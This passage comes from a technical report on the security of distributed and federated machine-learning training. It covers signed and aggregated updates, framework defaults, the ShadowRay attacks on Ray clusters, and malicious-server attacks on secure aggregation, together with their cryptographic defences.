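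Intermediate aggregators are harder to check because they are supposed to change messages. Suppose one of them receives +0.2, +0.4 and −0.1 from three workers and should send the root their sum, +0.5. If it sends +5 instead, the workers' signatures don't help, because no worker signed the sum. The aggregator's own signature proves only that it sent the +5. ETSI calls this kind of arrangement a chain of trust and notes that an attack on one machine affects every machine that relies on it.

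The root could ask for all the signed updates and add them up itself, but this would lose the bandwidth that the aggregator saves. It could instead check a random selection of the sums, as long as the aggregator doesn't know in advance which ones. If the root checks each sum with a probability of 10 percent, an aggregator that falsifies every sum has a 12 percent chance of going unnoticed for 20 rounds. Both methods also show the root individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to hide.

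### Enrolling workers and revoking stolen keys

Before the root can check a worker's signature, someone has to decide which public key belongs to that worker. This step often happens outside the protected system, by email or in person, and an attacker who substitutes his own key here will pass every later check.

The main frameworks organise enrolment in different ways:

- NVIDIA FLARE prepares a startup kit for each participant. NVIDIA describes an older version of the kit that contains the authority's certificate, the participant's certificate and the participant's private key. The authority signs every file in the kit.
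- In OpenFL, the organisation that runs the root usually acts as the certificate authority and verifies each worker's identity before it signs, according to OpenFL's *InfoSec Overview*. In a partly automated version, each worker uses a token to request its certificate, and the operator has to deliver the token securely (OpenFL leaves the method to the operator).
- In Flower's stricter mode, the operator registers each worker's public key with the root. The private key can stay on the worker.

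Startup kits are convenient, but the private key exists outside the worker from the beginning, so whoever prepares the kits could keep copies and impersonate any worker. Upgrades create more copies. NVIDIA's *Migration Guide* instructs operators moving from version 2.9 to 2.10 to copy each existing kit to a second workspace and run both versions side by side until the changeover. Flower avoids this problem if each worker generates its own keys. It also supplies a script that generates everyone's keys in one place, but recommends it only for prototypes.

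A thief with a worker's private key can join as that worker, as Sabo and colleagues did in their drone experiment. The key does not normally let the thief decrypt traffic recorded earlier, because modern TLS uses fresh Diffie–Hellman secrets for every connection and uses the long-term key only to sign the exchange. Stealing the root's key is more serious, because the thief can pose as the root to every worker.

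Certificates expire, which limits how long a stolen key remains useful. NVIDIA's are valid for 360 days, so a thief who gets a new key could use it for almost a year unless the operator revokes it. In Flower, the operator can remove a worker at any time, even during a training run. The removal is permanent, so the worker needs a new pair of keys to return. With certificates, the receiving machine also has to learn of the revocation, such as from a list the authority publishes. If it never checks the list, it will keep accepting the stolen key.

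Revoking a stolen identity does not remove the thief's earlier updates from the model. If the root has kept signed updates and saved models, it can find the first suspect update, restore the model saved before that round, and retrain without the stolen identity. If it kept only the averages, it cannot determine how much that worker contributed.

### Why encryption and noise do not guarantee integrity

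Homomorphic encryption and differential privacy protect private data, but neither proves who sent an update or whether someone changed it. Homomorphic encryption lets the root add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the result and adds random noise, so that the model reveals little about that example. Papers on federated learning often present these methods as security in general.

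Encryption can make it easy for an attacker to change a message in a controlled way without reading it. Suppose a worker encrypts the number 4 by adding a secret 10, and sends 14. An attacker who doesn't know the secret adds 5 and passes on 19. The receiver subtracts 10 and gets 9 instead of 4. Homomorphic encryption allows such changes by design, since the root must be able to add encrypted numbers. Many versions also encrypt with a public key, so an attacker can replace the worker's message with a newly encrypted one.

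*SecureDrive-FL*, published in August 2026, is a useful test because it combines both methods and reports results under a man-in-the-middle attack. Its workers train a model to recognise ten kinds of driver behaviour, such as texting or drinking, from more than 50,000 images. They clip each gradient to a maximum length, add noise, and encrypt the largest values in the update. They send the smaller values unencrypted, with a list of which values are encrypted. The table gives the accuracy after 120 rounds with six workers, and the running time without an attack.

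| Method | No attack | Man in the middle | Two of six workers malicious | Running time compared with plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.8% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 1.0× |
| Privacy noise only | 80.0% | 10.4% | 74.0% | 23.4× |
| Encryption of the largest values | 95.8% | 95.0% | 14.0% | 3.3× |
| Encryption of all values | 95.8% | 94.8% | 13.8% | 3.3× |
| Noise and encryption of the largest values | 82.2% | 78.2% | 73.6% | 25.3× |
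| Trimmed mean, without encryption | 94.4% | 95.2% | 91.4% | 0.9× |

The 95 percent figure doesn't support the paper's conclusion that encryption removes the danger from interception. As the paper defines the attack, the man in the middle encrypts a forged update with the public key and sends it in place of the worker's. The system has no signature or authentication code that would let the root reject it. The attacker can also change the unencrypted values directly, and nothing limits how large he can make them.

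The results for malicious workers are probably a better guide to the damage a man in the middle could do. With encryption alone, two malicious workers reduced the accuracy to about 14 percent, little better than guessing. A man in the middle on two workers' connections could train similar false updates, encrypt them with the same public key, and send them to the root, which couldn't tell the two attacks apart. The simulated man in the middle presumably did something less effective.

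The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging. Without any encryption, it kept 95.2 percent accuracy against the same man-in-the-middle attack, compared with 78.2 percent for the combined system. Since an unencrypted method can withstand the attack in this test, withstanding it does not prove that encryption protects integrity.

Noise alone worked well against malicious workers but failed completely against the man in the middle, probably because each worker limits its gradients before sending the update, and the man in the middle alters the update afterwards. A malicious worker could exploit the same weakness by not limiting its gradients, but the experiment does not appear to have included such a worker.

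*SecureDrive-FL* includes a check for active manipulation. After each round, the root measures the model's error on a clean set of examples. If the error differs from its running average by more than three standard deviations, the root discards the round and keeps the old model. This can reveal damage, but small changes will pass the check, and an attacker can make large changes to repeatedly cause the root to discard the honest workers' contributions. It is also unclear how the root would measure the error, because in the paper's algorithm only the workers can decrypt the combined update.

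Signing the encrypted update would stop an attacker on the channel from changing or replacing it unnoticed. *SecureDrive-FL* reports no running time for signatures or TLS, but the signing time can be roughly estimated from the size of its model, which has about 2.2 million weights, or 8.8 megabytes at four bytes each. A processor that hashes 500 megabytes per second needs about 0.02 seconds for an update of that size, and an Ed25519 signature normally adds less than a millisecond. Plain averaging took about 3.2 seconds per round, and the complete system took about 80. Encrypted updates are larger and would take longer to hash, but signing them would still add very little to the 80 seconds.

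The measured times also come from a single computer that ran all six workers, so they leave out network delays. Encrypting only the largest values saved no time over encrypting everything, because sorting and splitting the values took up the time saved.

### Security defaults in three frameworks

Many operators never change a framework's settings, so its defaults largely determine how well it protects its users. General-purpose tools such as PyTorch and Ray don't encrypt connections by default. Flower, NVIDIA FLARE and OpenFL do, but they differ in whom they allow to join.

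| | Flower | NVIDIA FLARE 2.8.1 | OpenFL 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default connection | TLS, with the root proving its identity | Mutual TLS | Mutual TLS |
| Who may join by default | Any worker | Workers with a certificate from the project | Workers with a certificate from the project |
| How workers identify themselves | A signed time in each request | A certificate, then a token with each message | A certificate |
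| How to turn encryption off | Start with the "insecure" option | Set the connection to "clear" | Set "use_tls" to false |

Flower's default mode confirms that requests come from the holder of a particular key, but it accepts any key. The check prevents one worker from taking over another's identity, but an attacker can still generate a hundred keys and join as a hundred workers. To keep strangers out, the operator has to turn on a stricter mode, which requires TLS.

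Flower's instructions also partly undermine its defaults. The basic setup in its deployment guide starts the root in insecure mode, and a separate guide explains how to add encryption. Someone who follows only the deployment guide will have a working system with no encryption. Flower's *Enable TLS connections* adds that connections between the framework's internal programs are unencrypted unless the operator configures them, and should stay within a trusted network.

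Of the two frameworks still under development, NVIDIA FLARE has the stronger defaults. Its simulator uses unencrypted connections, but this matters little if all the simulated workers run on one machine. NVIDIA also lists homomorphic encryption and differential privacy under data privacy, separately from communication security, which avoids the confusion in *SecureDrive-FL*.

The default plan in OpenFL's *Quickstart* requires certificates from both sides, though the same page explains how to run the exercise without them. OpenFL opens a new TLS connection for every request, so both sides repeat the signature checks each time. It never sends executable code to workers. They receive task names and run code that they installed and could inspect beforehand, so an attacker on the channel has less to gain than in a system that sends out programs. But OpenFL's development has ended, according to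 Flower's *OpenFL Migration Guide*, which Flower wrote with OpenFL's developers, so users can no longer count on fixes for newly found flaws.

ETSI does not set minimum requirements that would settle these differences. Its technical report TR 104 031 states that machines need to establish trust even within one organisation, and that collaborative systems need records that participants cannot later deny. For such records, it suggests certificate authorities with digital signatures, or a shared ledger that nobody can alter. It proposes future standards on communication between AI systems, the supply of data to them, and trustworthy collaboration with auditing. It does not specify a message format, a TLS version or a procedure for revoking keys.

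## Which real training systems run without these checks, and what has happened to them?

Flower, NVIDIA FLARE and OpenFL encrypt their connections by default. Their typical users are separate organisations that train a model together, but many large training runs stay inside one organisation, on machines it owns or rents, and use more general software. Much of that software relies on PyTorch, an open-source library whose distributed features let machines exchange gradients, weights and commands.

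According to the *Security Policy* included with PyTorch 2.6 (January 2025), PyTorch's distributed features have no authorization protocol and send messages unencrypted, "for performance reasons". They accept connections from anywhere and run whatever work arrives without checking it. Anyone with access to the network can therefore run any code with the privileges of the person who started PyTorch.

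An attacker who can run code on a worker can read its examples, copy the model or change the training program, so he doesn't need to calculate a forged update. He also doesn't need to intercept communication between two machines, because he only needs to reach one of them.

PyTorch's developers built its distributed features for internal communication, and in their security policy they warn against using them on untrusted networks. They state that they do not consider the risks described there to be vulnerabilities, so someone who reports that strangers can connect should not expect a fix.

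vLLM, a popular program for running trained language models, inherits these properties because its machines communicate partly through PyTorch. Some developers also use it during training to generate answers that another program scores. *Security*, in the documentation for vLLM 0.13, describes all communication between machines as "insecure by default", including the intermediate results they exchange when a model is split among them. It instructs operators to put the machines on an isolated network.

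According to the same page, PyTorch can open a small shared store that machines use to find each other, and by default this store listens on every network interface. If a server is connected to both a private training network and an office network, anyone on the office network can reach the store, even if the operator meant to use only the private one. This can also happen when vLLM runs on a single machine.

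Operators can set a key for vLLM's web interface, but the server requires it only for addresses that begin with "/v1". Anyone can use other addresses to run or pause the model without the key. The vLLM project therefore recommends a firewall that blocks every port except the one for users' requests, with a proxy in front of that port to filter those requests.

### Ray and the first ShadowRay campaign

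Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over a cluster of machines. Anyscale maintains Ray, which joined PyTorch and vLLM in the PyTorch Foundation in October 2025, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025). A user submits a job, which can be any command or program, and Ray runs it on the cluster. For years Ray did not check who was submitting the job, so anyone who could reach its dashboard over the network could run any job on the cluster.

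This behaviour is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalogue of software flaws, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Ray's developers dispute the entry. They argue that Ray exists to run the code people submit, and that operators are responsible for keeping strangers off the network. They published advice on secure deployment but no patch.

Attackers exploited the unpatched flaw in Ray between September 2023 and March 2024, according to OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet*. They used other people's clusters to mine cryptocurrency and stole passwords and data from running AI systems. The security company Oligo discovered the campaign, named it ShadowRay, and called it the first known campaign against AI workloads outside a laboratory.

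### ShadowRay 2.0

The flaw was still open in November 2025, when Oligo found a new group exploiting it. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how the attack worked and suggests it may have begun in September 2024.

The attackers first sent Ray servers across the internet a harmless job that contacted an address at interact.sh, a free service that records such contacts. Each contact revealed a server that would run a stranger's commands. To spread through a cluster, they used Ray's scheduler to list its machines and submit a job to each one. They needed no further flaw, because the machines in a cluster accept work from the scheduler. They then used some hijacked clusters to search for new victims.

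The attackers put most of their effort into mining without attracting attention. Their program counted a cluster's processors and GPUs and took 60 percent of them, which left enough for the owner's work to continue. They gave the mining software the names of ordinary system processes. In one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0 percent GPU use while a hidden program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. The attackers also shut down miners that rival groups had installed on the same machines.

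Attackers hijacked one cluster of more than a thousand machines that would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. A separate server gave them access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. They also took credentials for a company's production database and used some clusters to flood other servers with traffic.

Removing the attackers' accounts did little to stop them. They distributed their software through GitLab, a site for sharing code, until GitLab blocked them on November 5. By November 10 they had moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours.

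Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. A server counts as exposed if Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, can find it. Some of these servers were honeypots, decoys for attracting attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz say only that "a portion" of the total were vulnerable or already compromised.

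The size of the increase is also unclear. A caption in the same report describes a tenfold increase, but growth from a few thousand to 230,000 would be much larger. For the first campaign, Lumelsky and Elbaz use "thousands" for both the exposed servers and the compromised ones. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, which is another reason to treat the totals with caution. Its evidence that attackers controlled particular clusters is much stronger because it includes the attackers' commands, logs and mining accounts.

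### Tokens and a rejected vulnerability

Three days after Oligo's report, Anyscale announced that Ray would get its own authentication. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, acknowledged that Ray had not enforced any until then and had relied on the surrounding network for protection. From version 2.52, an operator can give a cluster a secret token, and Ray drops any request from a machine or user that does not include it.

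The feature was off unless the operator changed a setting, although Saglam described it as "opt-out", which would mean it was on by default. The security firm VulnCheck treated leaving it off by default as a new vulnerability, CVE-2025-34351, with a severity of 9.3.

According to NVD, the US government's database of vulnerabilities, the entry arrived on November 26, 2025, and VulnCheck withdrew it on December 2 at the request of MITRE, which oversees this part of the catalogue. It was withdrawn because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and because the entry conflicted with CVE-2023-48022, which Ray's developers dispute.

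The first reason makes the developer's assumptions the standard for judging the product. If a developer states that strangers will never reach the network, accepting commands from strangers does not count as a flaw. The rule is consistent, and without it the catalogue might fill with complaints about products that people had used wrongly. But an operator learns little about the risk from it. NVD also leaves rejected entries out of its search results by default, which made the warning that 2.52 left authentication off harder to find.

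Ray's *Token Authentication* still listed "disabled" as the default in May 2026, but the default later changed. The table follows the documentation Ray published in November 2026.

| Ray version | Cluster on one machine | Cluster of several machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2.51 and earlier | No token authentication | No token authentication |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Off unless the operator turns it on | Off unless the operator turns it on |
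| 2.59 and 2.60 | On in most cases | Off unless the operator turns it on |
| 2.61 | On | On |

Version 2.59 makes an exception for operators who start the root by hand. If they have not created a token, Ray prints a warning and starts the cluster without authentication. In version 2.61, the root does not start without a token unless the operator explicitly disables authentication. Ray 2.56.1 appeared in July 2026, so the change in 2.59 came at least seven months after the token feature. Clusters that nobody upgrades will keep the old behaviour.

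A token is also much weaker than mutual TLS. All the machines in a cluster share one token, so it cannot show which worker sent a message, and it never expires. Ray sends it in plaintext unless the operator encrypts the connection separately, so an eavesdropper can copy it and submit jobs. Even with a token, workers in a PyTorch training job started by Ray usually exchange gradients over PyTorch's own connections, which have none of these checks.

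### An attack through the browser

Version 2.52 also fixed CVE-2025-62593, a flaw that let an attacker reach a Ray server that was not exposed to the internet. Many developers run Ray on their own computers, where only local programs should be able to connect to it. The developer's web browser is one of those local programs, and it runs code from every site the developer visits.

Ray's developers had tried to block requests from browsers. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593*, Ray rejected any request whose sender gave a name beginning with "Mozilla", as browsers normally do. But web standards allow a page to change that name, and in Firefox and Safari this was enough to get past the check.

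Browsers also normally prevent a page from freely exchanging data with any site except its own. The attack got around this restriction with DNS rebinding. The attacker's domain name first points to the attacker's server, which delivers the malicious page. The attacker then points the name to the developer's computer. The browser identifies sites by name, so it treats Ray as part of the attacker's site and lets the page submit a job. A developer could trigger the attack just by visiting the wrong page or loading a malicious advertisement.

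OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), the security advisory for this flaw, attributes it to the developers' longstanding decision to leave Ray's job interface without authentication. A required token would have stopped the attack even after the browser check failed, because the malicious page would not have had it.

On August 17, 2026, almost nine months after the fix, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw. It gave federal agencies three days to install the update or stop using Ray, as The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports. CISA does not publish details of such attacks, so the number of victims and what happened to them are unknown. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), attackers can also use the flaw against Ray servers elsewhere on the developer's network.

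A related flaw became public in February 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) explains that Ray up to version 2.53 blocked browser requests that create or change something, but not requests that delete. A web page that could reach the dashboard could delete jobs or shut down a running service. It could not run code this way, so the main threat was to availability.

### Is a trusted network enough?

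The developers of PyTorch and Ray give two reasons for leaving out these checks. One is speed, which PyTorch's policy mentions without giving any measurements. A fast link in a training cluster carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. By a rough calculation, encrypting that much data would fully occupy ten processor cores if each can encrypt about 5 gigabytes per second, and a server with eight GPUs may have eight such links. Many clusters also move data directly between the GPU and the network card, so sending it through the processor for encryption would add more delay.

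This is a good reason not to encrypt gradients in software, but a poor reason to accept connections from anyone. Two machines can authenticate each other in a few milliseconds when they connect, and a training run may then last for weeks. A job submission to Ray is only a small message, so checking a token adds almost no overhead. Authentication at the start of a connection would not detect a gradient that someone altered later, but it would keep out an attacker who simply connects and sends commands, as the ShadowRay attackers did.

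The other reason is that a firewall can protect the cluster better. It covers every program at once, including the fast traffic that encryption would slow down. Requiring a login for Ray's dashboard also does little good if an attacker on the same network can run code through PyTorch instead. Relying on a firewall is sensible for a cluster that really is isolated and has a small group of trusted users.

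Many clusters are not isolated. Even if only a small fraction of the 230,000 exposed servers were real and unprotected, thousands of operators would still have failed to follow the instructions. Some may never have read them, since people often install Ray as part of another product. The browser flaw, by contrast, could affect a developer with a good firewall, because the malicious code arrived through a connection that the developer opened from the inside.

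A firewall also does not protect a cluster once attackers are inside it. After the ShadowRay attackers had reached one machine in a cluster, they used Ray to spread their program to the others. Requiring credentials at each step might have confined them to the first machine.

The attacks with a known point of entry came through servers exposed to the internet, so the record does not show that isolation fails when operators do it properly. But security companies find these cases partly by scanning the internet and cannot see inside private clusters, so an employee who misused a company's internal network might never appear in a public report.

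Some suppliers now provide the trusted network themselves. In version 3.0 of its OpenShift AI platform, Red Hat isolates Ray clusters and requires authentication by default, so security no longer depends on each user following the instructions. Ray made a similar change to its own defaults in version 2.61, and its developers still recommend isolation but no longer rely on it alone.

### Hijacked machines and altered models

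Attackers are still looking for exposed Ray servers. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes a late October 2026 intrusion investigated by Elastic Security Labs, a research group at the software company Elastic. The attackers got in through the part of Ray that accepts jobs, listed the machine's GPUs, and created a permanent way to log in. They then took full control of the operating system and hid their cryptocurrency-mining programs inside it.

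They also replaced the NVIDIA library that monitoring tools use to read GPU data. The false version reported that the GPUs were idle, with random temperatures between 36 and 46 degrees Celsius and random power readings between 100 and 200 watts, which would look normal for idle machines. Encrypting and signing these reports would not have helped, because they were already false when they left the machine. A root that relies on a compromised worker to report its own condition has the same problem.

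An attacker with this much control could make a worker malicious by using its genuine credentials to send false updates. On the root, he could edit the model directly. The published accounts of the ShadowRay campaigns and the SANSAR intrusion report stolen computing power, credentials and data, but neither of these attacks. Cryptocurrency mining can slow a training run, because workers often have to wait for the slowest one, but it does not change the gradients they compute.

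These accounts also don't describe anyone altering gradients in transit. That attack has worked in simulations, such as those by Castiglione and colleagues, but the attackers in these cases had little reason to try it. They could already run code on the machines, which is an easier way to change a model than rewriting messages on the network. Mining also pays immediately, whereas a corrupted model is useful only to someone with a particular target.

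The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tampered with gradients. An owner may eventually notice the electricity and computing time that a cryptocurrency miner uses, but a small change to a gradient leaves no such trace. If the system neither signs its messages nor checks their integrity, it also has no record that would reveal the change afterwards.

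## What if the root, which relays the keys, is the man in the middle?

An attacker who takes over the root can read every update without breaking into any channel, because the encrypted connections end there. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the root. Many later versions build on the protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017). This protocol lets the root learn only the sum of the updates, which is all it needs for averaging, but it also relies on the root to deliver the workers' keys to each other.

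### Adding up hidden numbers

Every pair of workers agrees on a random number, called a mask. The lower-numbered worker adds the mask to its update, and the other worker subtracts it. Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 hold the updates 3, 5 and 7. Workers 1 and 2 share the mask 4, workers 1 and 3 share the mask 2, and workers 2 and 3 share the mask 6.

| Worker | Update | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
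| 1 | 3 | +4 + 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | −4 + 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | −2 − 6 | −1 |

The root adds the masked values and gets 9 + 7 − 1 = 15. This equals the sum of the updates, 3 + 5 + 7, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The root can't work out the 3 from the 9 without knowing the masks. The real protocol keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, so even the size of a masked value reveals nothing about the update.

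An update may contain a million numbers, so exchanging masks of that length between all pairs would mean sending far too much data. Instead, each pair uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange to agree on a short secret, and both workers expand it into the same long series of random-looking masks. With 1,024 workers and about a million 16-bit values each, a worker transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, by Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, later reduced the overhead for large groups with a method in which, as *DisAgg* (2026) describes it, each worker shares masks with only a few randomly chosen neighbours. The choice has to be random, because a root that picked the neighbours would need to impersonate only those few.

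If a worker drops out, some masks remain in the sum. Suppose worker 3 goes offline before sending its −1. The root then has 9 + 7 = 16, which still contains the masks 2 and 6. Every worker therefore splits its secret key into shares in advance and gives one to each of the others. Any t shares are enough to rebuild the key, and fewer than t reveal nothing. The remaining workers send the root their shares of worker 3's key, and the root calculates the two masks and subtracts them to get 8. Removing masks this way can be slow. In a test with 1,000 workers and 100,000 values each, the root needed about five seconds if nobody dropped out and almost seven minutes if 30 percent did.

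But worker 3's message may only have been late. If the −1 arrives after the root has recovered the masks, the root can add 2 and 6 to it and get the 7. Each worker therefore adds a personal mask as well and gives out shares of it. The others reveal their shares of a worker's key if it dropped out, or of its personal mask if it reported, and an honest worker never reveals both for the same worker.

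### Replacing the keys

Phones usually can't connect to each other directly, so the root passes on their public keys and encrypted shares. The root learns nothing from this if it follows the protocol. But it could instead act like the man in the middle in the earlier key-exchange example, sending worker 1 two public keys of its own and claiming that they belong to workers 2 and 3.

Worker 1 has now agreed on its masks with the root. If the masks are 8 and 5 and its update is 3, it sends 3 + 8 + 5 = 16, and the root subtracts 13 to read the update. A personal mask doesn't help, because worker 1 also encrypts the shares of that mask with the false keys. The root can do the same to workers 2 and 3, add up the three updates, and continue training with the correct average, so nothing about the resulting model would look wrong.

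Mutual TLS doesn't prevent this attack because it secures each worker's connection to the root, which is the legitimate end of that connection. Workers need to verify each other's keys without relying on the root.

Bonawitz and colleagues describe two versions of their protocol. The simpler version keeps updates private only if the root follows the rules. The version for a dishonest root assumes that a trusted third party has given every worker a signing key and the keys for checking the other workers' signatures. Workers sign the public keys they send, so if the root substitutes another key, the signature check fails. Workers can then encrypt and authenticate their messages to each other, and the root can withhold these messages but not change them.

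The root can still lie about who has dropped out. It could tell some workers that worker 1 is gone and collect shares of worker 1's key from them, while telling the others that worker 1 has reported and collecting shares of its personal mask. To prevent this, the stronger version adds a consistency check in which each worker signs the list of survivors it received and reveals its shares only after seeing at least t valid signatures on the same list.

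Suppose ten workers take part, three of them secretly work for the root, and t is 7. To get both of worker 1's secrets, the root needs two different lists with seven signatures each, or 14 in total. The seven honest workers sign only one list each and the three dishonest ones can sign both, so the root can collect at most 13. In general, 2t must be greater than the number of workers plus the number of dishonest ones. In this example, the sum the root learns includes at least four honest updates.

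Bonawitz and colleagues timed only the simpler version. They expected the signatures and the extra check to add little overhead, which is plausible because most of the computing time went into generating masks.

### Inventing workers

With a fourth dishonest worker in this example, the root would have six honest signatures and eight dishonest ones, which is enough for two lists. The root's operator may not need to recruit anyone. A signature proves that a message came from registered worker 7, but worker 7 may be a program that the operator registered.

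Gilbert describes several ways to exploit this. The root can register many invented workers and give each honest worker a list of participants in which all the others are invented. Every signature is valid, and the root can read everything the honest worker sends to the others. The root can also fill a round with t invented workers, since t shares are enough to rebuild any secret. If somebody else selects the participants, the root can pretend that honest workers have dropped out until its own workers are the majority. These attacks don't contradict the security proof of Bonawitz and colleagues, which assumes a limit on the number of dishonest workers, but the root may be able to exceed that limit easily.

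Gilbert concludes that secure aggregation cannot withstand a malicious root without a trusted third party. This is hard to dispute, because a worker that communicates with the others only through the root cannot distinguish a thousand workers from one machine impersonating a thousand. He also argues that a trusted third party could hand out the masks itself. That would require much more trust, because the third party could then help the root unmask every update, including old ones, whereas a party that only registers keys never learns the workers' secrets.

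Gilbert's alternative is for each worker to add enough random noise that known methods can't reconstruct its data. Most of the noise cancels out in the average. With 100 workers, its typical size falls to a tenth. This needs no keys, but he tested it only against known attacks, and a better one might still reconstruct the data.

### Sending different models to different workers

Even if all the keys are genuine and all the workers are real, the root still chooses the model the workers train. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed how a root can use that choice to read one worker's update without breaking any cryptography.

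The root sends the real model to its target and a manipulated one to everyone else. If the root sets the weights of a ReLU layer to zero and its biases to zero or less, every neuron in the layer outputs zero for every example, so the layer's gradients are all zero. The root can do this throughout the network, so training changes almost none of the weights. In the example with three workers, workers 2 and 3 would then report 0 instead of 5 and 7. The masks cancel as usual, and the sum is 3, which is worker 1's update.

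The attack takes one round and works with any number of workers. Once the root has the update, it can try to reconstruct the worker's examples, as it could without secure aggregation.

The other workers can easily notice this version of the attack because all their gradients are zero. If they leave the round, too few remain for the root to remove the masks. Pasquini and colleagues therefore developed a less obvious version that affects only two of the model's parameters, or less than a thousandth of a percent. In the other workers' copies, the gradients for these two parameters are always zero. The root trains the target's copy so that these gradients become nonzero if a particular picture is in the batch. The root can then tell from the sum for these two parameters whether the target has that picture.

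On three collections of small photographs, this test was about 99 percent accurate for batches of up to 128 pictures, and over 96 percent in the worst case. It always detected the picture when it was in the batch, but similar pictures sometimes caused false positives. Honest updates also contain many zeros, so the other workers are unlikely to notice two more zeros.

The workers can stop both versions by checking that they all received the same model. Pasquini and colleagues propose that each worker sign a hash of the model it received and send it to the others through the root, and that workers stop if any two hashes differ. Including the hash in each signed update isn't enough if only the root checks it. Exchanging hashes among the workers sometimes takes an extra round of messages, during which more phones may drop out.

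They also suggest calculating the masks from both the shared secret and the model, which needs no extra messages. Suppose worker 1 has the real model and an update of 3, and calculates the masks 4 and 2 for workers 2 and 3. Workers 2 and 3 have the manipulated model, so they calculate 9 and 1 instead. Their updates are zero and the mask between them still cancels, so the sum is 3 + 4 + 2 − 9 − 1 = −1. The root wanted the 3, but it can't recover it without knowing the masks. Both methods rely on authenticated keys, since a root that has replaced the keys can forge the hashes or calculate the masks itself.

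*NOMAI* (2026) has a similar check for a system in which several committees of machines each hold a secret-shared copy of the model. Before training, one committee multiplies each difference between the copies by a random number and combines the results. The combined value is zero if the copies are identical and almost certainly nonzero if any copy differs.

These checks don't prevent the root from sending everyone the same manipulated model. *FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2025 showing that a malicious root may be able to reconstruct workers' data from the combined gradients alone. Workers therefore have reason to inspect the model as well as compare their copies.

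### Proving that a hidden update is small

Secure aggregation also hides the updates of malicious workers. If worker 3 reports 700 instead of 7, the sum of 708 may look wrong, but the root can't identify the worker responsible. It also can't use a trimmed mean, which needs the individual values. Bonawitz and colleagues planned to repeat a round with other workers if the result was obviously wrong, but they acknowledged that a worker who merely doubled its values might go unnoticed. They considered having workers prove that their values were in the right range, but at the time one such proof would have used more resources than the rest of the protocol.

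These proofs have since become much more efficient. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) added them to secure aggregation, and *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) reduced the number of messages they require. The worker first sends a commitment, a value that reveals nothing about the update but prevents the worker from changing it later. The worker then proves a statement about the update without revealing it.

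The proof in *Armadillo* uses the fact that every whole number from zero upwards is the sum of four squares. To show that a value x lies between −B and B, the worker proves that it knows four numbers for which

B² = x² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²

Suppose the limit B is 6. If x is 5, the four squares must add up to 36 − 25 = 11, and 9 + 1 + 1 + 0 works. If x is 7, they would have to add up to −13, which is impossible. The actual calculation uses remainders, which could make −13 look like a large positive number, so the worker also proves that none of the numbers is large enough for this to happen. Finally, the worker proves that the committed update is the one inside its encrypted message. Otherwise it could commit to a harmless update and send a different one.

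Limiting the size of each update greatly reduces the effect of a single false one. In the earlier example with ten workers, nine sent +0.1, and the attacker moved the average to −1 by sending −10.9. With a limit of 0.2, the attacker can only lower the average to 0.07. But thirty invented workers that each send −0.2 can still bring the average to −0.125 when there are ten honest ones, so the system also needs to control who takes part.

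On one core of a recent Apple processor, the proofs take a worker about one second for an update of roughly 1,000 values and 15 seconds for 16,000. If the time grew in proportion to the update's size, an update to Google's keyboard model, which has 1.4 million weights, would take about 21 minutes. Ma and colleagues intend their system for small models, but it needs only three rounds of messages, compared with 9 to 13 for the version of *ACORN* that can remove cheating workers and continue. Fewer rounds mean less waiting and fewer chances for phones to drop out.

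*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) ties the proofs directly to the encrypted updates, so it doesn't need the separate commitments that *Armadillo* uses. It also has workers prove that their masks match, so the root can identify a worker whose masks don't match.

Proofs that guard against malicious workers make it harder to prove security against a malicious root. *Armadillo*, by Ma and colleagues, proves privacy only for a root that follows the protocol, and describes how a dishonest root could abuse the design. A committee of workers holds shares of the keys that encrypt the updates. If a share doesn't match the sender's commitment, the committee member who received it complains and reveals the share. A dishonest root could therefore attach a false commitment to an honest worker's share and obtain the share from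 the complaint.

Ma and colleagues also argue that *ACORN* and an earlier system, RoFL, claimed privacy against a malicious root without a formal proof that covers the checks on updates. The usual proof simulates what the root sees using made-up updates, and adjusts some of the random values after the root has decided who dropped out. If workers have already committed to those values, the simulation can't change them, so the proof fails. This doesn't show that the systems are insecure, and Ma and colleagues note that a protocol with both properties may still be possible.

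### Who vouches for the keys?

Most of these protocols assume that workers already have each other's genuine keys. *Armadillo* does, and so does TACITA, a protocol from September 2025. According to the summary published by IACR (2025), an association of cryptologists, TACITA achieves full privacy "at the cost of assuming a PKI". A PKI, or public key infrastructure, is a trusted system for registering keys. Cryptographers can reasonably leave that system to someone else, but an operator who adopts the protocol has to provide it.

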